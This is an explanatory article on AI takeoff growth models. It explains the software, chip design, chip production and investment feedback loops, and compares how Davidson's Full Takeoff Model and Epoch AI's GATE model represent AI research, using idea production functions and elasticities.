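# Feedback loops in AI takeoff growth models: software, chip design and chip production

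## What a feedback loop is in a growth model of AI

A takeoff growth model is a set of equations for estimating how long AI would take to go from doing part of human work to doing all of it. Economists and AI forecasters build these models much as economists model national growth. They write down what AI progress depends on, set the strength of each dependence using past data or judgement, and run the equations forward year by year. The inputs are the money spent on AI, the number of human researchers, the price and number of computer chips, the past pace of software improvement, and a guess at how capable an AI system must be to do a given share of human tasks. The model then projects AI capability, the share of work that AI could do, and often economic output for each year.

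Takeoff is the part of such a path between AI that could do a stated share of human cognitive work, often 20%, and AI that could do all of it. The definition uses what AI could do because firms may be slow to adopt a system that can already do a job. Modellers choose both end points, and their choice affects how long takeoff lasts on the same path. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, start their version of the transition when a 1% increase in AI labour speeds up AI research more than a tenth as much as a 1% increase in human labour, and end it at nine tenths. They call both points arbitrary, and think the transition could take anywhere from months to decades whichever points are chosen.

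Most of the models track AI capability through effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. A company that trains its next model with ten times the computation, on software that needs a tenth as much for the same result, raises its effective compute a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). Davidson and his co-authors estimate that a jump the size of the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 has taken about three OOMs. On the software side, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

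Multiplying software efficiency by computation is a simplification. Cunningham's group also discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and colleagues that recent algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. If this is inherent to algorithms, better software eventually stops helping unless computation grows too, and a model that multiplies the two will overstate what better software can do alone. But the pattern may instead have arisen because researchers had little reason to look for algorithms suited to small runs while their budgets were growing.

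### The four loops

A feedback loop exists when a system's output later becomes an input to the same system. Many technologies have one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips powering the tools engineers use to design the next chips. The argument that AI has an unusually powerful feedback loop goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

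Good wrote about machine design in general. Recent modellers divide it into parts because the parts run at different speeds and need different things. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three technology loops, and economists add a fourth that involves money.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods used to build AI, and the better AI then improves them further. This loop can run on existing chips.

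In the chip technology loop, AI improves chips by doing the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips allow larger training runs and more copies of an AI working at once, so AI can do more research on chips.

In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials for chips and build and run the factories that make them. More chips mean more AI and better robots, which build more factories.

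In the investment loop, AI raises income, and part of that income buys more chips and more research. These make AI better, which raises income again.

The income can be that of a whole economy or a single company, and the investment loop already operates at company scale. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by 80,000 Hours, the leading AI companies' computing power grows by a factor of three to four each year and their revenue by a factor of four to five. However, outside investors still fund most of these companies' spending.

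People disagree about how long takeoff will last largely because they disagree about these loops. According to 80,000 Hours, those who mainly emphasize the software loop expect an explosion in AI capability lasting 3 to 12 months, while those who emphasize chips and robots expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

### The idea production function

To put a research loop into a model, one needs an equation for how research improves a technology. Economists call it an idea production function. The form that most takeoff models use descends from work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

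growth rate = constant × (efficiency)^(−φ) × (research input)^λ

Efficiency here is the level the technology has reached, such as how little computation the software needs for a given result or how much computation a dollar's worth of chips performs. The exponent φ (phi) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so a 1% rise in efficiency lowers its growth rate by φ%. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra research input turns into progress, and it falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has taken ever more research effort, as a φ above zero implies.

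The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/φ, is the research return, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, the effects of λ and φ must cancel, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, if software efficiency and research input both triple each year, r is 1. Forecasters usually estimate r this way. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the returns are strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

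When AI does all the research, r = 1 is the threshold between accelerating and slowing growth. With the same chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so research input is proportional to efficiency. Substituting efficiency for research input in the equation makes the growth rate a constant times efficiency to the power λ − φ. Each improvement therefore raises the growth rate if λ is larger than φ, which puts r above 1, and lowers it if r is below 1. 80,000 Hours describes the same condition as whether doubling the research effort, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms.

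So Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is not justified. Machines that design better machines produce accelerating progress only if the returns to design do not diminish too much. Cunningham's group make this objection to Good directly.

The equation also treats research input as a quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, in a benchmark model of this kind, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that each unit of computation yields on those tasks. Efficiency gains enlarge the AI workforce, while capability gains let it do new kinds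 of work.

### What closes a loop

A loop is closed when every link in it appears in the model's equations, so that a rise in AI capability changes the rate at which capability rises. Many models mention better software or better chips without closing the loop. A reader can tell whether a model closes it by checking what makes the technology improve.

A growth model may assume a trend, for example that software efficiency triples every year whatever else happens. It may instead make the growth rate depend on research spending, without including the researchers in any equation. Or it may have AI supply research labour. Only this third approach creates a research feedback loop, because the research input then includes a term that grows with AI capability.

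A practical check for a feedback loop is whether better AI would make the technology improve faster if every budget stayed the same. In the Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds, it would do so for software and chip design. In GATE, a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, it would not, because progress depends on spending. The same check works for chip production, although it is not research. There, better AI has to increase the number of chips produced with the same budgets.

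A model in which spending drives progress can still contain an investment loop. Better AI raises income, higher income raises the research budget, and the larger budget improves the technology, but only as fast as the money arrives. If the model instead assumes a trend for progress, it cannot contain this loop, because nothing else in the model can change the trend.

### How strong a loop is

Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Suppose that a 1% gain in software efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, that each 1% gain in capability adds 0.8% to research input, and that each 1% increase in research input eventually adds 0.5% to software efficiency. The original 1% gain then leads to a further gain of 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8%. The next two rounds add 0.64% and 0.51%, and all the rounds together, including the first 1%, add up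 to about 5%. If the middle elasticity were 1.2 instead of 0.8, the product of the three would be 1.2, and each round would add more than the one before.

The elasticities multiply because each link acts on the previous link's output. One weak link can therefore hold back a loop whose other links are strong, and an elasticity of zero breaks it. The check on budgets relies on this, because in a model whose equations leave out AI research labour, the elasticity of research input with respect to AI capability is zero. When one technology is part of several loops, modellers multiply the elasticities along each loop and then add the products.

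The last link in the example, from research input back to efficiency, is r. When AI does all the research and more efficient software means proportionally more AI researchers, the other links multiply to 1, so the strength of the software loop is r. The strength is lower when people do part of the research. Cunningham and his co-authors show that if a laboratory spends its research budget efficiently, an input's elasticity equals its share of the spending. If r is 1.5 and AI labour accounts for a fifth of research spending, the loop's strength is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. AI's share would have to reach two thirds for the strength to reach 1.

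The same group apply the calculation to real data, taking r as 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find that making software about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The loop then reaches a strength of 1 if each extra point makes AI research about 15% more productive, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is roughly 1. Anthropic's engineers estimate that its Claude models speed up their work about fourfold. Spread over the 16 points that Claude models gained between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, that is about 9% a point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.6.

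The group call this a very rough estimate and think the fourfold speed-up is very likely too high. Their figure for research input may also be too low, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Either error would make r too high, so the true loop would be weaker than 0.6. The estimate could also be too low, because 9% is an average over more than a year and the gain from each point has probably been rising.

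Elasticities can also fall as a loop runs. Suppose a training process has two necessary steps, and AI is good at improving only one of them. As that step uses less compute, the other accounts for most of the total compute, and further improvements to the first step hardly reduce the total. Progress is fast at first, then stalls until AI learns to improve the other step too.

### A one-off speed-up and lasting acceleration

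Replacing human researchers with AI can speed up progress immediately by increasing the amount of research done. Whether progress then keeps getting faster depends on the strength of the feedback loop.

Economists had worked out much of this before the takeoff models appeared. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first issued in 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones put automation inside the idea production function by treating research as a collection of tasks that machines take over from people. They treated it as natural that these tasks complement each other, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. In that case, if ideas get harder to find, a single rise in the automated share gives a one-off gain, and growth then returns to its old rate because the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year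 raises growth permanently, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines do every research task, growth can accelerate until the equations reach infinity at a finite date.

They also found that explosive growth need not wait for full automation if tasks substitute for each other more easily. In that version the condition is a product of two terms, one for how strongly ideas raise the stock of capital and one for how strongly capital raises the flow of ideas, and growth explodes when the product exceeds 1. (Their φ is the exponent in an equation for the absolute increase in ideas, so the φ in the growth-rate form above equals one minus theirs.)

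Suppose software efficiency doubles every year while people do the research, and λ is 0.5. If AI then takes over all the research, using a fixed stock of chips, and supplies ten times as much research input, the growth rate immediately rises to about 3.2 times its old level, whatever the value of φ.

Growth after that depends on φ. If φ is 1, r is 0.5 and growth slows from its new peak. By the time the software is ten times as efficient, progress has fallen back to its pace before automation and is still slowing. If φ is 0.25, r is 2, and at the same point progress is 5.6 times as fast as before automation and still speeding up. With no other limits, the equation reaches infinite efficiency in a little under two years, so something outside the equation, such as a physical limit, would have to slow growth before then.

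A short takeoff does not require lasting acceleration, however. If takeoff needed just that tenfold improvement in software, it would take 3.3 years at the old pace and about ten months with r at 2. With r at 0.5, it would take two years, even though progress slows throughout.

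## The 2023 compute-centric model: AI as a researcher in software and chips

In the Full Takeoff Model, AI does a growing share of the research on both software and chips. Tom Davidson designed the model at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI wrote the code and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, along with a website where readers can change the inputs.

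*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computation to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks. With Davidson's inputs, the median takeoff lasts about three years.

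Davidson started from Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of when developers could train AI that transforms the economy. Cotra assumed that software and hardware efficiency would improve along steady trends. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson describes two major changes to her model. He made both kinds of progress depend on research effort, and he let AI do part of that research well before it can do everything.

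### One time step

Each step of the simulation begins with the largest training run in the world. Three numbers multiply together to give its effective compute:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Davidson counts computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and measures software efficiency relative to the algorithms of 2020.

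The effective compute of the run then determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. Davidson's best guess is that AI needs 10^32 FLOP of effective compute to do 20% of tasks and 10^36 to do all of them, and he interpolates for the shares in between. He calls this four-OOM distance the effective FLOP gap. The gap is very uncertain, and he thinks anything from one to eight OOMs is plausible.

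In the model, AI takes over a task only if there are also enough chips to run it in place of the people who do the task now. This requirement rarely limits automation, because training an AI takes so much more computation than running it. On Davidson's best guesses, by the time someone has trained an AI that can do every cognitive task, the world could run about ten trillion copies of it.

The model next divides the world's capital, labour and effective compute among three activities: producing goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each activity has a production function, an equation that relates its inputs to its output. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, these inputs are capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation, and total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses its other inputs.

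Each step's outputs change the inputs to the next. Income from goods and services pays for new capital and chips. Hardware research raises computation per dollar, and software research raises software efficiency. The next training run therefore has more effective compute, and the AI it produces can do more of the research.

Davidson sets the growth rates of human labour and total factor productivity in advance. In his model, AI speeds up research only in AI software and chips, not in fields such as medicine or farming.

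### What automation adds to output

All three production functions have a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which means that one parameter sets how easily plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A simplified version, in which people and AI do all the tasks, shows how the parameter works:

output = [average over all tasks of (work done on the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If ρ (rho) is 1, extra work on any task fully makes up for missing work on another. If ρ is negative, the tasks with the least work limit the total. Davidson's best guess is −0.5.

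Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and the people who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human work. If AI does that same amount of work on each automated task, output doubles. More AI raises output further, but only up to a limit. Because ρ is negative, the automated tasks' terms in the average shrink toward zero as AI does more work on them, and the remaining terms give (0.5 × 2^(−0.5))^(−2) = 8. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, depending on how much AI there is.

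Automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies it by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64. Most of the gain comes when few tasks remain for people.

Davidson uses the same calculation for research. Automating half of all research tasks at least doubles the research done that year. He adds that this is only the immediate gain, because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner.

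In the full model, there is also a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do, because they need machines and equipment. This caps output even with unlimited AI, and only more capital can raise the cap. In software research, the computer chips used to run experiments play the role of machines. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no extra capital would raise world output about sixfold but speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. He therefore expects equipment shortages to limit the economy much more than they limit hardware research.

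### From research to efficiency

The research equations have the form introduced in the previous section. Each doubling of cumulative research input produces 5.2 doublings of computation per dollar and 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so r is 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. The model also has a parallelisation penalty, which serves the same purpose as λ.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimates r for hardware by dividing the growth rate of computation per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative spending on semiconductor research. The computation a dollar buys on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, grew about 28% a year between 2006 and 2022, while cumulative research spending grew about 5.4% a year, which gives an r of 5.2. Across a wider range of chips, Davidson gets 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. Returns seem to have fallen, and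 the model lowers r further, towards zero, as chips approach physical limits.

The evidence for software is weaker. Estimates based on the number of authors publishing in three areas of machine learning put the growth in research input at 20% to 42% a year, but Davidson thought the true growth was probably lower. OpenAI had found that the computation needed to match an early image-recognition system halved every 16 months. Davidson assumed slower progress in the algorithms that matter for human-level AI, with efficiency doubling every two and a half years.

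Both of these rates look slow beside the ones that Cunningham's group use, but the group's r of 1 is not far from 1.25.

Both of Davidson's values are above the threshold of 1, but laboratory equipment and chips for experiments can run short in the model. The software r of 1.25 is close enough to the threshold that a modest shortage could bring the loop below it.

Chip research also responds slowly to new money because its input is cumulative. If annual spending on hardware research suddenly starts to grow 17% a year instead of about 5%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10% growth, because decades of past research make up most of the total. Davidson worries that this is too cautious, since spending might also jump immediately. Once AI can do many of the research tasks, it can provide such a jump in labour, though not necessarily in money.

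### The loops that the equations close

The software loop is closed because AI does part of the software research, and better software raises the effective compute for training new AI and running copies of it. A shortage of chips for experiments can slow the loop.

The chip technology loop is also closed. AI does part of the hardware research, which raises the amount of computation each dollar buys. The same spending then pays for a larger training run and more AI researchers. Both loops therefore pass the previous section's budget test, which *GATE* (2025) fails because it has no AI researchers.

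The model partly closes the investment loop. AI raises world output, and spending on chips grows with it. For example, if AI lifts economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. But the share of output that goes to chips and research follows rules that Davidson set in advance.

Those rules change once, at a point he calls "wake up", when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks and investors and governments recognise its value. Human labour and capital in hardware research then grow about 17% a year instead of 4%, and human labour in software research grows 25% instead of 20%. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run also starts to roughly triple each year until it reaches a cap. More capable AI makes this change happen sooner, but after that, further gains in capability raise spending mainly through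 economic growth.

Davidson describes these rules as "hacky" because he does not model why firms invest or whether a larger training run will pay for itself. If AI companies turned out to capture little of the value they create, spending could grow far more slowly than the rules allow, and the model would not account for this.

### Chips without chip factories

The model does not include chip factories or robots. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson interprets world spending on computation as the number of chips, and computation per dollar as the computation each chip performs. Hardware research improves the chips, and spending determines how many there are. This leaves out that fast-rising demand could make each chip more expensive.

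After wake up, the number of chips bought each year grows about 22% a year. Davidson based this on the growth of comparable industries and the time it takes to build a chip factory. The revenue of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and 29% from 2019 to 2021. Munitions production in the Second World War mostly grew 20% to 45% a year, though munitions are simpler to make than chips. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, which suggests growth of 14% to 35% a year if the number of factories can double in that time. Davidson averaged the midpoints of the ranges these comparisons suggested. He would be surprised by a figure below 10% or above 40%.

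All of these comparisons are with industries that people ran. A chip production loop would need AI or robots to change the growth rate itself. Davidson expects this to happen, and writes that after human-level AI, AI could raise the output of existing factories and speed up the construction of new ones, but he did not put an equation for it in the model.

AI does affect the number of chips indirectly. As AI automates work across the economy, output grows, and spending on chips grows with it, on top of the 22%. Davidson defends this link by arguing that AI may greatly increase chip production even if it does little for some other industries. In the model, chip production then speeds up exactly as much as the economy as a whole. This could be too slow if firms put robots into chip factories first, or too fast if chip factories are unusually hard to automate. With budgets held constant, better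 AI would not increase the number of chips, so by the previous section's test the model does not close the chip production loop.

The model treats physical work the same way. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft points out that Davidson represents a shortage of robots by raising the share of production that needs capital. This can slow the economy down, but it cannot show AI progress leading to better or more numerous robots. A reader who thinks robots will soon build most things has to change the capital share by hand.

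The model includes a lag between hardware research and production of the best new chips, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade factories or build new ones. Software has no such lag, so new algorithms raise effective compute at the next time step. The model also distinguishes the chips made in a year from all the chips in use. When production starts to grow faster, the total in use takes time to catch up, which makes takeoff slightly longer.

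### Why research tasks come first

Davidson assumes that AI needs somewhat less training to do a given share of research tasks in software and hardware than to do the same share of tasks in the whole economy. By the time AI could automate 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already have automated 40% of the tasks in AI research.

The reviewer gives several reasons for expecting this. AI research involves a lot of coding, and computers can often check whether code works, which provides almost unlimited training data. Benchmarks make progress easy to measure. The work needs little physical labour, and few industries have more expertise or incentive to adopt AI. But research also demands deep understanding and creativity, and the reviewer is unsure whether AI would do these tasks early or late.

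Davidson estimates that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up progress about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. The simplified formula above gives minimum gains of 1.25 and 1.67, so his estimates assume that AI adds little beyond freeing people to work on other tasks. At this early stage, the number of AI copies running has little effect on the speedup.

The effect grows during takeoff. With best-guess inputs, the model gives a takeoff of about 12 years if only human investment drives progress and about 5 years if AI also does part of the work. In the first case, people use AI only for demonstrations. This removes AI from the whole economy as well as from research, so the difference combines the effects of the software, chip technology and investment loops. In a narrower comparison using randomly sampled inputs, allowing for the chance that research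 is easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortens the median takeoff from about four years to about three.

Research automation also explains why most of the acceleration comes at the end. Davidson reports how long each quantity takes to double, in years, at different times before AI could automate all cognitive tasks. The figures are medians from the same sampling:

| Years before full automation | Software efficiency | Computation per dollar | World output |
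|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Ten years out, the loops add little to the progress in software and chips that human effort alone would produce. In the last year, software doubles in under three months. Davidson thinks the model's world output grows too fast, because the model leaves out the time firms need to put AI to use.

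### Objections to the loop structure

Delays between inventing an AI and using it matter most when growth is fastest. The reviewer argues that runaway growth in software requires those delays to shrink towards zero, since the technology cannot improve every few weeks if researchers need months to adopt each improvement. Davidson answers that delays should be short in AI research and chip production, which face less regulation than consumer products and have no wary customers. His definition of tasks that AI can "readily" do also allows up to a year for adjustment, which narrows the effective FLOP gap.

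The reviewer doubts that a narrower gap can stand in for a delay, because the path of takeoff could be quite different. The table supports this objection, since an adjustment period of even three months would be longer than software's doubling time in the last year. The end of the model's path therefore depends on AI researchers adopting new systems almost at once. In his own forecast, Davidson makes takeoff about 30% longer than in the model, to allow for delays and for practical work that the equations leave out, such as collecting data.

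The reviewer also disputes the model's multiplication of software by hardware, citing measurements by Droppo and Elibol. These show transformers, the design behind today's language models, pulling further ahead of an older design as training runs grow. If that pattern continued from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, the software gain from this one change would be about 150 times larger than the model assumes. With three such changes, the model could be off by a factor of several million.

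Cunningham's group discusses the same pattern. If it is a general property of algorithms, the software and chip loops strengthen each other more than the simple product in Davidson's model allows. But the reviewer's calculation extends one comparison between two designs across twelve orders of magnitude, so the factor of 150 is little more than an illustration.

The reviewer also questions whether efficiency can represent all software progress. Prompting a language model to reason step by step lets it solve problems it otherwise can't, and the reviewer sees this as a new kind of ability that no measure of training efficiency captures. A few such discoveries could complete takeoff without the gradual feedback the model describes. Davidson accepts that jumps are possible but finds the specific arguments for them unconvincing. He gives about a 6% chance to a jump near human level worth more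 than ten years of earlier progress, and he adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year.

Longer thinking also affects the loops because an AI that generates many answers and picks the best can match a model that took far more computation to train. More chips for running AI would then increase the share of tasks it can do, not just the number of copies. The reviewer wanted the default version to include this effect. Davidson reports that including it brings full automation about five years closer in his best-guess scenario, and he thinks it could cut the training computation needed by one to three orders of magnitude.

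Experiments may limit software research more than Davidson supposes. This depends largely on ρ for AI labour and the chips that run experiments. According to *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, participants in the later debate generally agree that ρ is negative but disagree about how far below zero it is. The evidence is inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits CES functions to figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline version, labour and computation are substitutes, but in a version that accounts for the growing size of the largest models, they are complements, so a shortage of chips would hold research back however many AI researchers there were.

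Davidson lists two further simplifications. The model has no separate input for training data, so AI cannot speed up its own progress by producing better data, and a shortage of data cannot slow that progress. In the model, people also move instantly to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. In practice, time spent retraining would leave fewer people working on the remaining research tasks than the model assumes.

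The reviewer asked for tests against the past, such as running the model from 2012 and comparing its results with the following ten years. Such tests could check the rates at which human effort improves software and chips. They would reveal much less about the feedback loops, because Davidson assumes that, when he wrote, AI could readily automate less than 1% of the economy's cognitive tasks. Testing the loops properly requires data from a period when AI does a measurable share of AI research.

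## GATE: progress bought with money, without AI researchers

Davidson set the growth of AI spending by hand, while GATE calculates it from how much investment in AI would pay off. But GATE has no AI researchers, so software and chips improve only as fast as research funding allows, however capable AI has become.

A *GATE* simulation starts in 2025, when AI can do about 10% of the tasks in the economy, and automation is complete when AI can do all of them. These tasks include physical work, whereas Davidson counted only cognitive tasks. AI would need robots and other equipment for many physical tasks, but the model does not include them, which the launch post lists as a limitation.

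### The loop through output

In GATE, an imaginary decision-maker that economists call a social planner makes every choice. The planner tries to maximize people's consumption over time, valuing future consumption somewhat less than present consumption. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides effective compute between training AI and running it. With a planner, the modellers don't have to guess how AI companies would compete.

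The loop begins with spending on chips and research. A dollar spent on chips initially buys about 10^18 operations a year. Expanding the stock of chips faster costs disproportionately more, and about 30% of the stock wears out each year. Hardware research raises the number of operations a dollar buys, but only for new chips. Software research makes both new and existing chips more productive. Multiplying the stock of computation by software efficiency gives the effective compute available that year.

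Part of the effective compute goes into the largest training run, and the size of that run determines the share of tasks that AI can do. With the default settings, full automation requires 10^36.5 FLOP of effective compute. Below about 10^30.5, the share stays at its initial 10%. Above that, each OOM adds about 15 percentage points. Giving a trained AI more computation for each task can replace up to about two and a half OOMs of training.

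The rest of the effective compute runs what the *GATE* paper calls digital workers. Replacing one person takes 10^15 FLOP a year at the easiest task and 10^24 at the hardest. Digital workers, people and capital together produce output. The tasks complement each other, as they do in Davidson's model, so the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit total output. Output rises when AI takes over more tasks or when more digital workers do each task, and the planner then has more to spend on chips and research.

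Epoch AI's documentation for GATE calls this an automation feedback loop. This investment loop is more complete in GATE than in the Full Takeoff Model because expected gains from automation determine the share of output invested in AI.

That link is very strong in the model, perhaps too strong. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the default simulation puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The model's starting estimate of actual spending on AI chips is about $200 billion a year. Workers around the world earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so a planner who foresees AI doing all of their work will spend heavily to speed that up.

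Two optional settings make the planner more cautious. One makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, to reflect that real companies capture only some of them. The other makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks. Together they reduce initial AI investment from 24% to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, say they do not fully understand the remaining gap. They accept that the model may be wrong, but they treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

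### Research measured in dollars

For research, GATE uses the idea production function that descends from Charles Jones's work, with dollars as the research input:

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × (software efficiency)^(−φ) × (dollars spent on software research)^λ

The constant θ (theta) makes the equation match recent progress. Hardware efficiency follows an equation of the same form with its own constants. Growth also slows as each technology approaches an assumed ceiling. Halfway to the ceiling, measured in OOMs, growth is half of what the equation gives. These are the default values:

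| | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending at the start | $5 billion a year | $100 billion a year |
| Growth in efficiency at the start | 70% a year | 27.5% a year |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| φ | 0.32 | 0.077 |
| λ/φ | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Ceiling, relative to the start | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |

Nothing on the right-hand side of the equation depends on how capable AI is. The share of tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers both affect output, but neither appears in the research equations. The limit on computation also excludes AI researchers, because all effective compute goes to training or to digital workers who produce output. According to a footnote in the *GATE* paper, this version does not let AI automate research.

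Epoch's modellers measured research input in dollars so that they would not have to track human and AI research labour separately. They add that spending becomes a better measure as AI replaces researchers, and that anyone who expects a shortage of human researchers to hold back progress can lower λ.

The default λ is already low. Evidence from the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good data, suggests that 1% more research labour raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.4%. GATE then assumes that 1% more money buys only 0.35% more research labour, presumably because some of the money goes into higher pay for scarce researchers. Multiplying the two gives a λ of 0.14. Doubling the software research budget therefore speeds up progress by only about 10%, and even a hundredfold increase does not quite double it.

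For hardware, this adjustment may count the scarcity of researchers twice. GATE sets φ using Davidson's estimate that r is 5.2, but Davidson measured progress against research spending, so his estimate may already reflect how much research the money bought.

With these settings, once software is ten times as efficient as at the start, keeping its growth at 70% a year would take about 190 times the original budget, or nearly $1 trillion a year, even without a ceiling. The same tenfold gain in hardware would require only about 3.5 times the original budget.

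### How much the missing researchers matter

AI still affects research indirectly, because the money for research comes from output that AI helps produce. The *GATE* paper does not calculate how much this indirect effect captures, but its equations and default values allow a rough comparison.

If AI raises world output tenfold and the planner spends the same share of it on software research, the research budget rises tenfold and software progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast. If AI instead supplied ten times as much research labour directly, progress would be about 2.5 times as fast under the original λ of 0.4. GATE therefore gives research a smaller boost even if AI automates research at the same pace as everything else.

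The assumption that research labour grows much more slowly than spending makes sense while laboratories compete for a small number of people. It makes less sense once AI can do the research, because a laboratory can then double its researchers by doubling the chips they run on. GATE keeps λ at 0.14 even after AI can do every task. A user can raise λ to as much as 1, but the higher value applies from the first year, when people still do most of the research.

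The difference is larger if AI learns to do research before it learns to do most other work. If AI supplied ten times as much research labour but did little in the rest of the economy, output would hardly change, so GATE's research budgets and rates of progress would hardly change either. Davidson's model can represent this case because it allows research tasks to need less training than other tasks. GATE has no separate research tasks and ranks all tasks by a single measure of difficulty.

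The software loop is weak when it runs through output. Suppose AI can do every task and software research receives a constant share of output. A 1% gain in software efficiency then provides 1% more digital workers, which raises output by 0.65%, because labour has a weight of 0.65 in the default production function. Research spending also rises by 0.65%, which eventually raises software efficiency by another 0.65 × 0.44 = 0.28%. If AI researchers did all the work instead, the loop's strength would be r, which is about 1.25 on the evidence that the modellers used for software. So in GATE the loop's strength is far below the threshold of 1, while with AI researchers it would be slightly above it.

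GATE's economy can still accelerate without a strong software loop. The same calculation for hardware gives about 1.2, and extra output also buys more chips and machines directly. This continues until hardware and software approach their ceilings. After that, the model tends towards steady growth, because AI lets investment increase labour without limit, as it already could with machines.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that GATE cannot produce a software intelligence explosion as people usually imagine it, with AI improving rapidly while the economy grows at a fairly normal rate. Software efficiency can rise by several orders of magnitude in one simulated year, but only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. At the default values, software efficiency would have to grow about 6.6 times as fast as it does initially to rise a hundredfold in a year. With λ at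 0.14, that would take a research budget more than 30 times the size of the world economy, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

Adding AI research to a model does not guarantee fast growth, however. Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas, and calibrated it with historical evidence on automation. They project that the acceleration will make output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060, because people remain slow at the tasks they still do. GATE also has tasks that hold back the others, yet it predicts far faster growth without any AI researchers. Much of the difference must therefore come from something other than the research loop. One likely source is the speed of automation, which GATE's planner can increase by spending a large share of world output on it.

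### What the reviewers and developers say about the gap

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the model for Epoch AI. He thought it showed better than earlier models how AI could earn money that pays for more chip factories. But he found its treatment of the hardest takeoff questions unconvincing and called some of its assumptions "fatal". In his view, they amount to ignoring AI that outperforms people in speed or quality.

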